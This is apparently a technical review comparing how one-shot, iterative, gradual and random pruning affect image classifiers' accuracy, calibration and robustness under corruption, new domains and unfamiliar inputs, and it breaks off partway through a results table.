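# Reliability of pruned networks under distribution shift: one-shot, iterative and random pruning compared

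## How are networks pruned, and how is reliability under shift measured?

Pruning makes a neural network smaller by removing some of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Researchers have pruned networks since the 1980s, chiefly to save memory and computing time once a network is in use. They often remove 90% of the weights with little loss of accuracy on ordinary test data, which come from the same source as the training data. A classifier in use also receives blurred photographs, snow scenes, pictures from other cameras and objects that belong to none of the classes it knows. Published results conflict on whether a pruned network handles such inputs as well as the full network did, partly because "pruning" can refer to several different procedures and "robustness" to several different quantities.

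### Weights times mask

Write a network's weights as one long list $W$ with $d$ entries. A mask $m$ is a list of the same length that holds only zeros and ones, and the pruned network has the weights $W \odot m$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If $W = (0.9, -0.1, 0.4, 0.02, -0.6)$ and $m = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1)$, the pruned network keeps 0.9, 0.4 and −0.6 and has zeros elsewhere. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, define sparsity as the share of weights removed,

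$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum_i m_i}{d},$$

which comes to 40% in the example. At 80% sparsity one weight in five remains.

Some papers use other conventions. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) uses "sparsity" for the share of weights that remain, so its 25% is 75% in the usual sense. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) gives compression ratios instead. A ratio of 20× means that 5% of the weights remain, which is a sparsity of 95%.

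A pruning mask determines how many weights each layer loses (the layerwise ratios) and which weights those are. Uniform pruning removes the same fraction of weights from every layer. Global pruning ranks all the network's weights in a single list and removes the lowest-ranked ones, so the ranking determines the layerwise ratios.

A pruned network is compared with its dense reference, the unpruned network of the same architecture trained on the same data. This shows what a user gives up by replacing the full network with the pruned one. Pruned networks can also be compared with small dense ones of similar weight count, which helps to judge whether pruning is a good way to obtain a small model. Zhu and Gupta (2017) made this second comparison in *To prune, or not to prune*. A MobileNet (a compact image classifier) pruned to 1.09 million weights reached 67.7% accuracy, while a dense version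 with 1.32 million reached 63.7%.

The sparsity a network can reach without losing accuracy varies considerably. Frankle and colleagues call a sparsity "matching" if removing the smallest weights after training leaves the network as accurate as the dense one. The highest matching sparsity was 73.8% for ResNet-20 and 93.1% for VGG-16, two convolutional classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. It was 67.2% for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes. Pruning to 90% sparsity is therefore within the limit for VGG-16 but well beyond it for ResNet-20.

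### Removing weights from a network that has trained densely

One-shot pruning starts from a fully trained dense network. It ranks the weights, usually by magnitude (absolute value), removes enough of the smallest ones in a single step to reach the target sparsity, and retrains the remaining weights because removal typically lowers accuracy. In the five-weight example, a target of 40% removes 0.02 and −0.1, which gives the mask shown.

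Retraining can take several forms, and the differences turn out to matter. Renda and colleagues give exact definitions for a network that first trained for $T$ epochs (passes through the data) and now retrains for $t$ more:

- Fine-tuning continues from the final weights $W_T$ at the last, smallest learning rate, the step size of training.
- Weight rewinding puts the surviving weights back to $W_{T-t}$, their values $t$ epochs before the end, and repeats the original learning-rate schedule from that point.
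- Learning-rate rewinding keeps the final weights $W_T$ and rewinds only the schedule.

Their ResNet-56, for example, trains for 182 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.1 for the first half, 0.01 from epoch 91 and 0.001 from epoch 136. Fine-tuning for 91 epochs keeps the rate at 0.001 throughout. Retraining for 91 epochs with either form of rewinding uses 0.01 for 45 epochs and then 0.001. Rewinding for the full 182 epochs starts again at 0.1. On ordinary test data, weight rewinding beat fine-tuning on every network and dataset tried, and learning-rate rewinding matched or beat weight rewinding.

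Iterative pruning alternates between training the network and removing a fraction of the remaining weights. The fraction is usually 20%, so $0.8^k$ of the weights remain after $k$ rounds (80%, 64%, 51.2% and so on). Ten rounds leave 10.7%, a sparsity of 89.3%, so reaching 90% takes an eleventh round, which raises sparsity to 91.4%. (Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) say ten rounds in *Rigging the Lottery*, which is right only after rounding.) To reach sparsity $s$ in exactly $n$ rounds, each round has to keep a share $(1-s)^{1/n}$ of the remaining weights. For 90% in ten rounds that share is 0.794, so each round removes 20.6%. The same arithmetic explains the odd-looking sparsities common in this literature. The matching limits of 67.2%, 73.8% and 93.1% are $1-0.8^5$, $1-0.8^6$ and $1-0.8^{12}$, although Frankle and colleagues pruned to them in one step, to be fair to methods that cannot train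 between rounds.

*One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) compares a geometric schedule, which removes a fixed share of the remaining weights each round, with a constant schedule, which removes the same number of weights each round. To reach 80% sparsity in four rounds, the constant schedule removes a fifth of the original weights per round, so its last round removes half of what is left. The geometric schedule keeps 66.9% of the remaining weights in every round, including the last. Geometric pruning gave better ordinary accuracy in most of the paper's comparisons. One-shot pruning did well at low sparsities, particularly in convolutional networks, and iterative pruning did better at high ones. Iterative pruning also takes far more training. With full-length retraining, eleven rounds amount to about twelve trainings, while the dense reference gets one, and this difference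 confounds any comparison between the two.

Iterative pruning with weight rewinding became well known through the lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin proposed that a dense network with random initial weights $W_0$ contains a small subnetwork which, trained alone from those same initial weights, reaches the dense network's test accuracy in no more training steps. The subnetwork is defined by a binary mask $m$ with few ones, so its training starts from $m \odot W_0$. They found such "winning tickets" by training the dense network, removing the smallest weights and resetting the rest to their initial values. When they gave the same masks new random weights instead, the networks learned more slowly and lost accuracy after less pruning.

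Resetting the surviving weights to their initial values did not preserve accuracy in larger networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) reported that pruned ResNet-50 networks reset this way fell 2.4 points short of dense accuracy, but that resetting the weights to values from early in training restored full accuracy. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) uses the term "iterative magnitude pruning" more broadly, to include learning-rate rewinding, which never returns the weights to an early state.

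Gradual pruning does everything within one training run. Zhu and Gupta let the network train densely for a few epochs (or start from a trained one) and then raise the sparsity from an initial value $s_i$, usually zero, to a final value $s_f$ on a cubic curve:

$$s(u) = s_f - (s_f - s_i)\,(1 - u)^3.$$

Here $u$ is the fraction of the pruning schedule completed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The procedure recomputes the mask at regular intervals, and varying the interval between 100 and 1,000 training steps made little difference to the result. For a final sparsity of 90%, the network has lost 52% of its weights a quarter of the way through the schedule and 79% by the halfway mark. Most of the pruning therefore happens early, while there are many redundant weights and the learning rate is still high enough for the remaining weights to adjust. When an InceptionV3 network was pruned to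 87.5% sparsity, its accuracy nearly collapsed in mid-training, recovered almost as fast, and finished at 74.6% on ImageNet, compared with 78.1% for the dense network.

### Networks that are sparse from the start

All of these procedures spend at least some training on the full network. Pruning at initialization avoids that expense by choosing the mask before any training. In the best-known version, from Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, every weight $w_j$ gets an imaginary switch $c_j$, set to 1, and the score is the rate at which the loss $L$ (the error that training minimises) changes as the switch turns down. By the chain rule that rate is the weight times its own gradient, so the ranking depends on

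$$\left| w_j \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} \right|.$$

SNIP computes its scores from one batch of data, 128 images in the CIFAR experiments. It keeps the highest-scoring weights and then trains the sparse network in the standard way. GraSP, the method of *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow* (2020), also uses second derivatives and prunes the weights whose removal least harms the flow of gradients through the network. SynFlow uses no data and prunes in a hundred small steps, with a score designed to keep any layer from losing all its connections.

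Frankle and colleagues randomly shuffled the masks from SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow within each layer, without changing how many weights each layer kept. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, whereas the same shuffle lowered the accuracy of networks pruned by magnitude after training. Masks from untrained networks therefore seem to convey little beyond the number of weights to keep in each layer, while masks from trained networks also convey which connections to keep. On VGG-16, SNIP and SynFlow matched the dense network's ordinary accuracy up to 59% sparsity, and magnitude pruning after training matched it up to 93.1%.

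If only the layerwise pruning ratios matter, the surviving weights within each layer can be chosen at random. With a fixed random mask, this choice is made before training and never changes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, trained such networks with several sets of layerwise ratios, some uniform, some taken from SNIP or GraSP, and some set by a rule that prunes larger layers more heavily.

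Dynamic sparse training also starts with a random mask but changes it during training. Every 100 steps, RigL, the method of Evci and colleagues, drops the active connections with the smallest magnitudes and adds the same number where the gradient is largest. It replaces 30% of the active connections at first and fewer later. New connections start at zero, so adding them does not abruptly change the network's output. The updates stop about three quarters of the way through training. An older method, Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), drops connections by the same rule but regrows them at random. Both methods keep the sparsity constant throughout training.

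Another family of methods prunes networks without training their weights. Edge-popup keeps the random initial weights and uses the training data to search for a mask under which the network classifies well. Biprop does the same and also reduces the weights to two values. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) included both in its comparison of pruning methods under shift.

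| Procedure | Timing of the mask | Basis of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | Before training | Chance, within given layerwise ratios |
| Pruning at initialization (SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow) | Before training | A score on untrained weights |
| Dynamic sparse training (SET, RigL) | Before training, with revisions during it | Chance at first; then trained weights for removal, and chance (SET) or gradients (RigL) for regrowth |
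| Edge-popup, biprop | During a search that replaces weight training | A score learned from the training data |
| Gradual pruning | During training, in many small steps | Magnitude of the partly trained weights |
| One-shot pruning | After training, once | Magnitude of the trained weights |
| Iterative pruning, with fine-tuning or rewinding | After training, and again after each retraining | Magnitude of the trained weights |

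Diffenderfer and colleagues group methods differently, partly by what happens to the remaining weights. They call both gradual pruning and one-shot pruning with fine-tuning "traditional", although gradual pruning removes weights during training and one-shot pruning removes them afterward.

One-shot pruning usually means pruning a trained network in a single step. Evci and colleagues also use "one-shot pruning" to describe SNIP (single-shot network pruning), which prunes random weights in a single step before training. These are different methods, and results for one are not evidence about the other.

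The term "lottery ticket" covers networks produced by several different procedures. Frankle and Carbin found tickets by both one-shot and iterative pruning, but preferred iterative pruning because it gave smaller tickets. In their follow-up on linear mode connectivity, Frankle and colleagues mostly pruned iteratively on small datasets and in one shot on ImageNet, to save computation. The GraSP paper's title uses "winning tickets" for masks chosen before training, and Diffenderfer and colleagues also class edge-popup's untrained networks as "lottery ticket-style". Interpreting a claim that lottery tickets are robust therefore requires checking which procedure produced them.

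### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any systematic difference between a network's training data and the data it is later used on. Corruption is the easiest kind for pruning studies to use, because a program can apply it to an existing test set and the labels stay correct. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation) at five levels of severity, so every test image appears in 75 corrupted versions. ImageNet-C does the same for ImageNet.

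A re-collected test set consists of new images gathered by following the original collection procedure as closely as possible, with no artificial damage added. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are the standard examples. Classifiers still do worse on them than on the original test images. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) compared such shifts with artificial corruptions by image frequency, meaning how finely the changes vary from pixel to pixel. The shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 is mainly in the low frequencies, as are changes in brightness and contrast, while Gaussian and impulse noise are in the high frequencies. Testing a pruned network on noise is therefore quite different from testing it on newly collected photographs. In an average over all 15 corruptions, a loss on one group can also mask a gain on another.

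In a new domain, the classes stay the same but the images are of a different kind, such as drawings instead of photographs, or scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. This change is usually much larger than the difference between two photographic test sets, and harder to describe with a formula.

Liu and colleagues also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, on images from classes outside its training set. These images came from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Accuracy is meaningless here because none of the network's possible answers is correct. Instead, the network should be less confident on these images than on images from the classes it was trained on.

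Both of these problems are called "out-of-distribution" or "OOD". Diffenderfer and colleagues use "OOD robustness" to mean accuracy on corrupted images of known classes, while Liu and colleagues' OoD results measure how well a network separates known from foreign classes. A network can improve on one and get worse on the other, so the two papers can both be right even if their results seem to conflict, and similar results don't mean they tested the same thing.

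### The measures

Corruption accuracy is the share of the damaged images classified correctly, averaged over corruption types and severities. Diffenderfer and colleagues report corruption accuracy and clean accuracy (accuracy on the undamaged test set) as percentage-point differences from the dense reference, averaged over five training runs.

The usual measure for foreign inputs is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen foreign one. The score is often the network's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its top answer. For example, if three familiar images get confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 and two foreign ones get 0.70 and 0.40, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and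 perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so a network can be badly overconfident about everything and still have a high AUROC.

Expected calibration error (ECE) picks up exactly that fault. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

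$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

For example, suppose 100 predictions are split into two bins. The upper bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 54 (90%) are right. The lower bin has 40 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 points, so ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$, or seven points. Lower ECE is better, but a poor classifier can also have a low ECE. On a balanced ten-class test, a network that guesses at random and reports 10% confidence has an ECE near zero. ECE also depends somewhat on the number of bins, which makes small differences between papers hard to interpret.

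Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, averaged over all inputs. Unlike ECE, it needs no bins. An input adds 0.11 to the sum being averaged if the correct class was given 90%, 0.69 if it was given 50%, and 4.6 if it was given 1%, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. NLL can rise after pruning because of more wrong answers or more misplaced confidence, and accuracy and ECE are needed to tell which got worse.

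### The raw drop and the excess drop

Pruned networks often differ in accuracy from their dense references even without distribution shift. On ImageNet, Evci and colleagues measured 76.8% accuracy for a dense ResNet-50 and, at 80% sparsity, 74.6% for RigL and 70.6% for a fixed random mask with uniform ratios. Finding the same ranking on corrupted images would not by itself show a difference in robustness, because classifiers that are less accurate on clean images tend to be less accurate on other images too.

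Invented figures show how to take this into account:

| Invented example | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Fall under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reference | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| Pruned network | 94% | 71% | 23 points |
| Difference | 1 point | 4 points | 3 points |

The pruned network scores 71% on corrupted images, four points below the unpruned network's 75%. But it is also one point worse on clean images. The same one-point loss on corrupted images would have left it at 74%, so only the other three points are relevant to reliability under shift.

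The subtraction assumes that a point of clean accuracy is worth one point of corruption accuracy, and that is a convenience, not a law. Across many models, accuracy on shifted data tends to follow accuracy on clean data along a line whose slope depends on the datasets. Effective robustness replaces the one-for-one assumption with that line:

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{shifted}} - \text{accuracy predicted from clean accuracy}.$$

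If the dense reference lies on the line, and each point of clean accuracy in this range corresponds to two points under corruption, the pruned network's predicted accuracy under corruption is 73%. Its effective robustness is then minus two points, compared with minus three from simple subtraction. With a slope of four, there would be no deficit. Readers can't choose among these estimates if a paper reports only the raw drop.

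Fridovich-Keil and colleagues fitted the line separately for each architecture, on a transformed accuracy scale, and found that clean accuracy often predicted shifted accuracy well across pruning methods. The linear relation broke down for pixelation, Gaussian noise and impulse noise. On those corruptions, effective robustness is measured from a line that the networks do not follow, so directly comparing the accuracy lost on clean and corrupted data may be less misleading, since its assumption is explicit. Small differences call for repeated training runs with either measure. The accuracy of Renda and colleagues' dense ResNet-56 varied by about 0.2 points on clean data alone, and an excess drop combines the errors of four such measurements.

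## Does ordinary pruning with fine-tuning make a network less reliable?

Much of the worry about pruned networks goes back to *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019). Hooker and colleagues pruned networks gradually, using Zhu and Gupta's schedule. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several sparsities so that they could compare populations instead of single runs. Clean accuracy fell slowly, from 76.68% for the dense networks to 75.02% at 70% sparsity and 72.60% at 90%.

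On ImageNet-C, they expressed each loss as a share of the dense networks' accuracy on the same corruption. The table covers eight of the twelve corruptions they list and also gives each loss converted to percentage points.

| Test images | Dense | 70% sparse | 90% sparse | Loss at 90%, points | Loss at 90%, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.68% | 75.02% | 72.60% | 4.1 | 5% |
| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 37.91% | 25.29% | 16.9 | 40% |
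| Shot noise | 43.82% | 39.88% | 30.80% | 13.0 | 30% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43% | 42.01% | 32.88% | 12.6 | 28% |
| Pixelation | 57.34% | 54.93% | 51.31% | 6.0 | 11% |
| Zoom blur | 37.16% | 34.60% | 31.78% | 5.4 | 14% |
| Brightness | 69.49% | 67.50% | 64.12% | 5.4 | 8% |
| Contrast | 42.30% | 41.34% | 38.04% | 4.3 | 10% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 40.89% | 38.75% | 36.87% | 4.0 | 10% |

The worst loss of accuracy is 40% in relative terms, or 17 percentage points. The paper's main text attributes it to shot noise, but according to the accuracies in the appendix it occurred on impulse noise. Relative losses also make hard corruptions look worse than easy ones, even when the absolute loss is the same. Accuracy falls by 5.4 points on both zoom blur and brightness, which is a relative loss of 14% for zoom blur and 8% for brightness.

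Subtracting the 4.1 points lost on clean images makes a larger difference. The excess loss is still 8 to 13 points for the three kinds of noise, but it averages one point over the other nine corruptions and never reaches two. At 70% sparsity, it is about two points for noise and 0.4 for the rest. The extra damage therefore occurs mostly under noise, and most of it appears at a sparsity where ResNet-50 has already lost clean accuracy. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also found that Gaussian and impulse noise were among the few corruptions for which clean accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on corrupted images.

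Hooker and colleagues also used ImageNet-A, 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.36%, or from about 67 correct images to 27. This relative drop of 59.8% is larger than for any corruption, but the dense network already failed on about 99% of the images, so even a small absolute drop is a large relative one. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five highest-ranked, fell from 7.56% to 4.47%, only about a percentage point more than it fell on clean images.

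### Images on which pruned and dense networks disagree

The paper's other main result is that, on the ordinary test set, pruning tended to change the answers for images that were already hard for dense networks. For each image, Hooker and colleagues compared the most common answer among the dense networks with the most common answer among the pruned ones, and called the image a "pruning identified exemplar" if the two differed. At 90% sparsity, 5,136 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images were pruning identified exemplars. Dense networks got 39.8% of these right, compared with 76.75% of all the test images.

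Eighty-five volunteers then labelled 1,230 images without knowing which were in dispute. Of the disputed images, 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others; 59% showed several objects, compared with 40%; and 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9%.

Part of this pattern follows from the definition. If the dense networks are almost evenly split between two answers, a slight change can tip the majority. The paper's results for quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, suggest how often this happens. Going from 32 bits to 16 kept accuracy within 0.03 points but still produced 2,019 disputed images, compared with 1,819 for pruning to 30% sparsity. So perhaps 3,000 of the 5,136 disputed images is a fairer estimate of how many heavy pruning itself changed.

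The comparison by class is more convincing. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes rose or fell significantly relative to overall accuracy. At a threshold of p ≤ 0.05, about 50 classes would be expected to do so by chance, and 58 did after 16-bit quantization. The losses were larger on average than the gains, so accuracy on particular classes can fall sharply even when overall accuracy falls only modestly.

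### New domains and the removal of whole filters

*Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger hidden losses. It uses Office-31, a dataset of about 4,100 pictures of 31 kinds of office object from three sources: Amazon product photographs, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Shen and colleagues took ResNets of 18 to 152 layers pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on one source, pruned and retrained them on that source, and tested them on the other two.

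Their method removes whole filters, the pattern detectors of a convolutional layer, starting with those whose absolute weights have the smallest sum. This is structured pruning. It produces a smaller dense network that runs faster on ordinary hardware, but it is a much coarser operation than removing individual weights. Four of their networks, cut to the size of a ResNet-18 (11.19 million weights), show what ordinary accuracy can miss:

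| Original network | Weights removed | Accuracy on training source, dense and pruned | Accuracy on other sources, dense and pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 47% | 91.5%, 89.7% | 72.3%, 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 53% | 92.6%, 89.3% | 76.6%, 61.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 74% | 93.6%, 90.9% | 71.4%, 51.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 91.3%, 89.0% | 78.6%, 41.8% |

The pruned ResNet-152 lost 2 points of accuracy on its own source and 37 on the others. An unpruned ResNet-18 reached 68.8% on the other sources, better than all four networks pruned to the same size. At the smaller size of 4.51 million weights, a network pruned from ResNet-18 reached 66.2% on the other sources, while one pruned from ResNet-152 reached 20.1%.

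Shen and colleagues conclude that larger networks are more prone to lose robustness. But cutting a larger network to a given size means removing a larger share of it, so their comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of the share removed. In a rough comparison of their figures at similar shares, size has no consistent effect. With about 80% of the weights gone, ResNet-34 lost 42 points on the other sources, ResNet-50 lost 51 and ResNet-152 lost 37. With about 60% gone, ResNet-18 lost 2.5 and ResNet-152 lost 9. Whichever effect is responsible, the practical advice to start from a small network if a small one is the goal holds for this method.

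The measurements are also noisy. The SLR camera's validation set has about 50 images, so one image changes the score by two percentage points. On one of the six shifts, the dense ResNet-101 scored 24% and a pruned version scored 56%, which suggests that results can vary widely between training runs. The learning rate for retraining also differed between architectures.

Pruning ranked last among the compression methods in the paper. Quantization to 8 bits, which cuts memory by three quarters, lowered the score by about 1.2 points on the other sources. Knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher", ranked between the two. A ResNet-18 with ResNet-152 as its teacher scored 69.1%, far above the 41.8% of the pruned network of equal size. But a ResNet-18 with no teacher scored 68.8%, so the advantage came almost entirely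 from using a small dense network. The ResNet-18 also started from ImageNet weights. The paper describes the pruned networks in one place as "trained again" and in another as retrained "from scratch", and if the second wording is literal, they had lost the benefit of pretraining.

### Pruning with augmented training data

Hoffmann, Agnihotri and colleagues at the University of Freiburg ranked pruning above distillation in *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs* (2021). They worked with a hundred ImageNet classes and used two kinds of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. AugMix blends an image with several distorted versions of itself, and DeepAugment passes images through an image-processing network with randomly perturbed weights.

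They trained a ResNet-50 this way, removed half of its individual weights by magnitude, and retrained it with the same augmentation. Clean error rose from 6.2% to 7.3%, while error on corrupted images rose only from 20.6% to 20.8%, so pruning did not reduce corruption robustness as measured by excess loss. Error on renditions of the same classes, such as paintings and cartoons, rose from 40.9% to 45.0%, about three points more than the rise in clean error. A distilled ResNet-18 of the same size did worse on all three tests, with errors of 10.6% on clean images, 26.0% on corrupted images and 50.0% on renditions.

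The two groups probably disagree because they removed different parts of the network. When Hoffmann and colleagues tried Shen and colleagues' filter-pruning method on smaller networks, performance deteriorated quickly, while removing individual weights mostly preserved it. Shen's low ranking of pruning therefore seems to apply to filter pruning rather than to pruning in general.

Hoffmann's group also pruned a ResNet-18 trained on augmented data to 90% sparsity without losing much accuracy under shift, so having fewer weights doesn't inevitably cause a loss as large as the one Hooker reported. A plausible explanation is that retraining restores whatever improves accuracy on the training data. Tolerance of noise doesn't improve accuracy on clean photographs, so a dense network that happens to have some can lose it in pruning and not regain it in retraining. It does help on augmented data,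 so retraining on those can restore it.

One of their experiments varied only the images used to choose the mask. Hydra, a pruning method that learns a score for every weight, chose masks with or without augmented images, while training and retraining used augmentation in both cases. Choosing masks with augmented images lowered corruption error by 1.1 to 1.9 points. By comparison, training a dense ResNet-18 with augmentation lowered it from 50.7% to 28.0%. The training data evidently matter far more than the data used to choose which weights to remove.

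Augmentation may not be what protected the pruned networks, because Hoffmann and colleagues ran part of the comparison without it and magnitude pruning of individual weights still mostly preserved accuracy. They also retrained with learning-rate rewinding instead of ordinary fine-tuning. The ResNet-50's lower sparsity, the smaller number of classes and the retraining schedule could each explain some of the difference from Hooker's result.

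Other studies of ordinary pruning also disagree. Diffenderfer and colleagues describe their results for traditional pruning as consistent with Hooker's, but *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) reports that pruned networks were about as accurate on corrupted inputs as the unpruned ones, or more accurate.

### Newer architectures

All of these networks are convolutional. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, also studied two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and SwinV2, which process an image as a set of patches. They pruned these and two ResNets on ImageNet, using iterative pruning with learning-rate rewinding, and tested them on 17 sets of altered images, including silhouettes, false colours and noise. Accuracy generally fell as sparsity rose, and at high sparsity the larger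 network of each type lost more. ResNet-18 was a partial exception, with gains on silhouettes and altered colours after some rounds of pruning. The results show that pruned transformers also lose accuracy under shift. They don't show whether the loss is greater than on clean images, because the study did not subtract the clean-image loss.

Fine-tuning can lower a network's accuracy even without pruning, so a comparison with the original dense network can overstate the effect of pruning. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) studies pruned vision transformers on ordinary ImageNet images. Zhang fine-tuned the dense network, DeiT-III, for the same two epochs as its pruned versions, and the dense network's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%. A version at 70% sparsity reached 80.4%, which is 3.3 points below the original network but only 1.2 points below the fine-tuned one. The main comparisons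 by Shen and Hoffmann don't include a fine-tuned dense network, so some of what they attribute to pruning could be an effect of retraining.

### Does spare capacity serve unusual inputs?

Hooker and colleagues suggest that much of a network's excess capacity helps it with atypical and out-of-distribution inputs. They argue, roughly, that natural data have a long tail of rare cases, which a network can get right only by memorising the few examples it has seen. On this account, pruning removes the capacity needed for memorising, so accuracy falls first on rare cases. It also falls on shifted inputs, because they resemble rare cases.

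The first part has support that has nothing to do with pruning. The theory in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) treats a label as memorised if a network predicts it after training on that example and probably would not have done so otherwise. For an example $(x, y)$ in a training set $S$, the degree of memorisation is

$$P\bigl[f_S(x) = y\bigr] - P\bigl[f_{S \setminus (x,y)}(x) = y\bigr],$$

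where $f_S$ is a network trained on $S$ and $f_{S \setminus (x,y)}$ is one trained without the example. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the value is 0.7. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated such values from networks trained on subsets of the data and found that memorisation clearly improved accuracy on several standard benchmarks. In the linear models of *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), memorisation of rare features went with low error out of distribution as well.

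Pruning can also limit memorisation, at least in an extreme case. Lee and colleagues used SNIP to remove 99% of the weights of a small network for handwritten digits. The sparse network learned the true labels almost perfectly but, unlike the dense network, could not fit randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels have no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. But this was pruning before training, and the result does not show which memorised examples a trained network would lose if 70% or 90% of its weights were removed.

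There is also little evidence that networks hold rare cases in a separate place that pruning might remove. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) describes experiments that reset individual layers to earlier states of training. The results suggest that memorised atypical examples are spread across many layers. Zhang's experiments show that weights removed as surplus can still have specific functions. After pruning DeiT-III to 70% in one step without retraining, Zhang restored some of the removed weights, choosing those that link the units on which the dense network's decision about one class depends. This undid 93% of the damage, measured by the log-probability of the correct class and summed over 100 classes. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. However, the experiment concerns whole classes on ordinary images, and retraining might have made up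 for the lost weights.

The evidence is weakest for the link between losing rare cases and doing worse on shifted inputs. Hooker's volunteers found corruption in 13.7% of the disputed images and 14.4% of the others, so pruning did not disproportionately affect corrupted pictures in the ordinary test set. Yet the largest losses on ImageNet-C were under artificial noise. The images that suggest a loss of memorised cases are of a different kind from those that show a loss of robustness, and no experiment here checks whether the networks that lose more rare examples also do worse under shift.

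Redundancy may explain the noise results better than memory does. A unit that averages $k$ independent noisy signals reduces the variance of the noise by a factor of $k$, so a unit with a tenth of its connections may cancel much less of it. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of the transformer's internal units at their average values, the fine-tuned dense network kept 74% of its accuracy, networks at 70% sparsity kept 50 to 55%, and networks at 90% kept almost none. That disturbance was internal, so the parallel with noisy images is only suggestive. Hoffmann's ResNet-18 kept most of its accuracy on corrupted images at 90% sparsity, so if redundancy is the cause, suitable training can make up for much of its loss.

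## Does iterative pruning with rewinding avoid the loss?

Two studies from 2021 reached opposite conclusions about iterative pruning. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues found that networks tolerate less pruning on corrupted images than on clean ones, and they advise against pruning at all where unexpected shifts may occur. Diffenderfer and colleagues found that iterative pruning with rewinding could make a network more accurate on corrupted images than the dense network. They attributed earlier negative results, including Liebenwein's, to unsuitable pruning methods or networks that were too small. However, both studies appear to have used learning-rate rewinding.

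### How much pruning a shift allows

Liebenwein and colleagues ask how far a network can be pruned before it does noticeably worse than the dense one on a given kind of data. They call this limit the prune potential. For a dense network with $d$ weights $W$ and data from a distribution $D$, it is

$$P(W, D) = \max_m \left(1 - \frac{\lVert m \rVert_0}{d}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\bigl[\ell(y, f_{m \odot \hat W}(x)) - \ell(y, f_W(x))\bigr] \le \delta.$$

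Here $\lVert m \rVert_0$ counts the ones in the mask, $\hat W$ holds the retrained weights, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The margin $\delta$ is half a percentage point. Only masks that the pruning procedure produces are eligible, so the prune potential is the highest sparsity tried at which the pruned network's error stays within $\delta$ of the dense network's.

Their second measure, the excess loss, is the rise in error when test data change from the training distribution $D$ to a shifted one $D'$:

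$$e(W, D') = \mathbb{E}_{D'}\bigl[\ell(y, f_W(x))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[\ell(y, f_W(x))\bigr].$$

Subtracting the dense network's excess loss from the pruned network's gives the excess drop.

The study covers six networks trained on CIFAR-10, two trained on ImageNet, and DeeplabV3, which labels the regions of photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset. Two of its four pruning methods remove individual weights, one by magnitude and one (SiPP) by magnitude combined with the signals that pass through each weight on sample images. The other two remove whole filters. All corruptions were at the third of five severity levels. The prune potentials for magnitude pruning were as follows:

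| Network | Clean images | Average over corruptions | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 84.9% | 66.7% | 0% |
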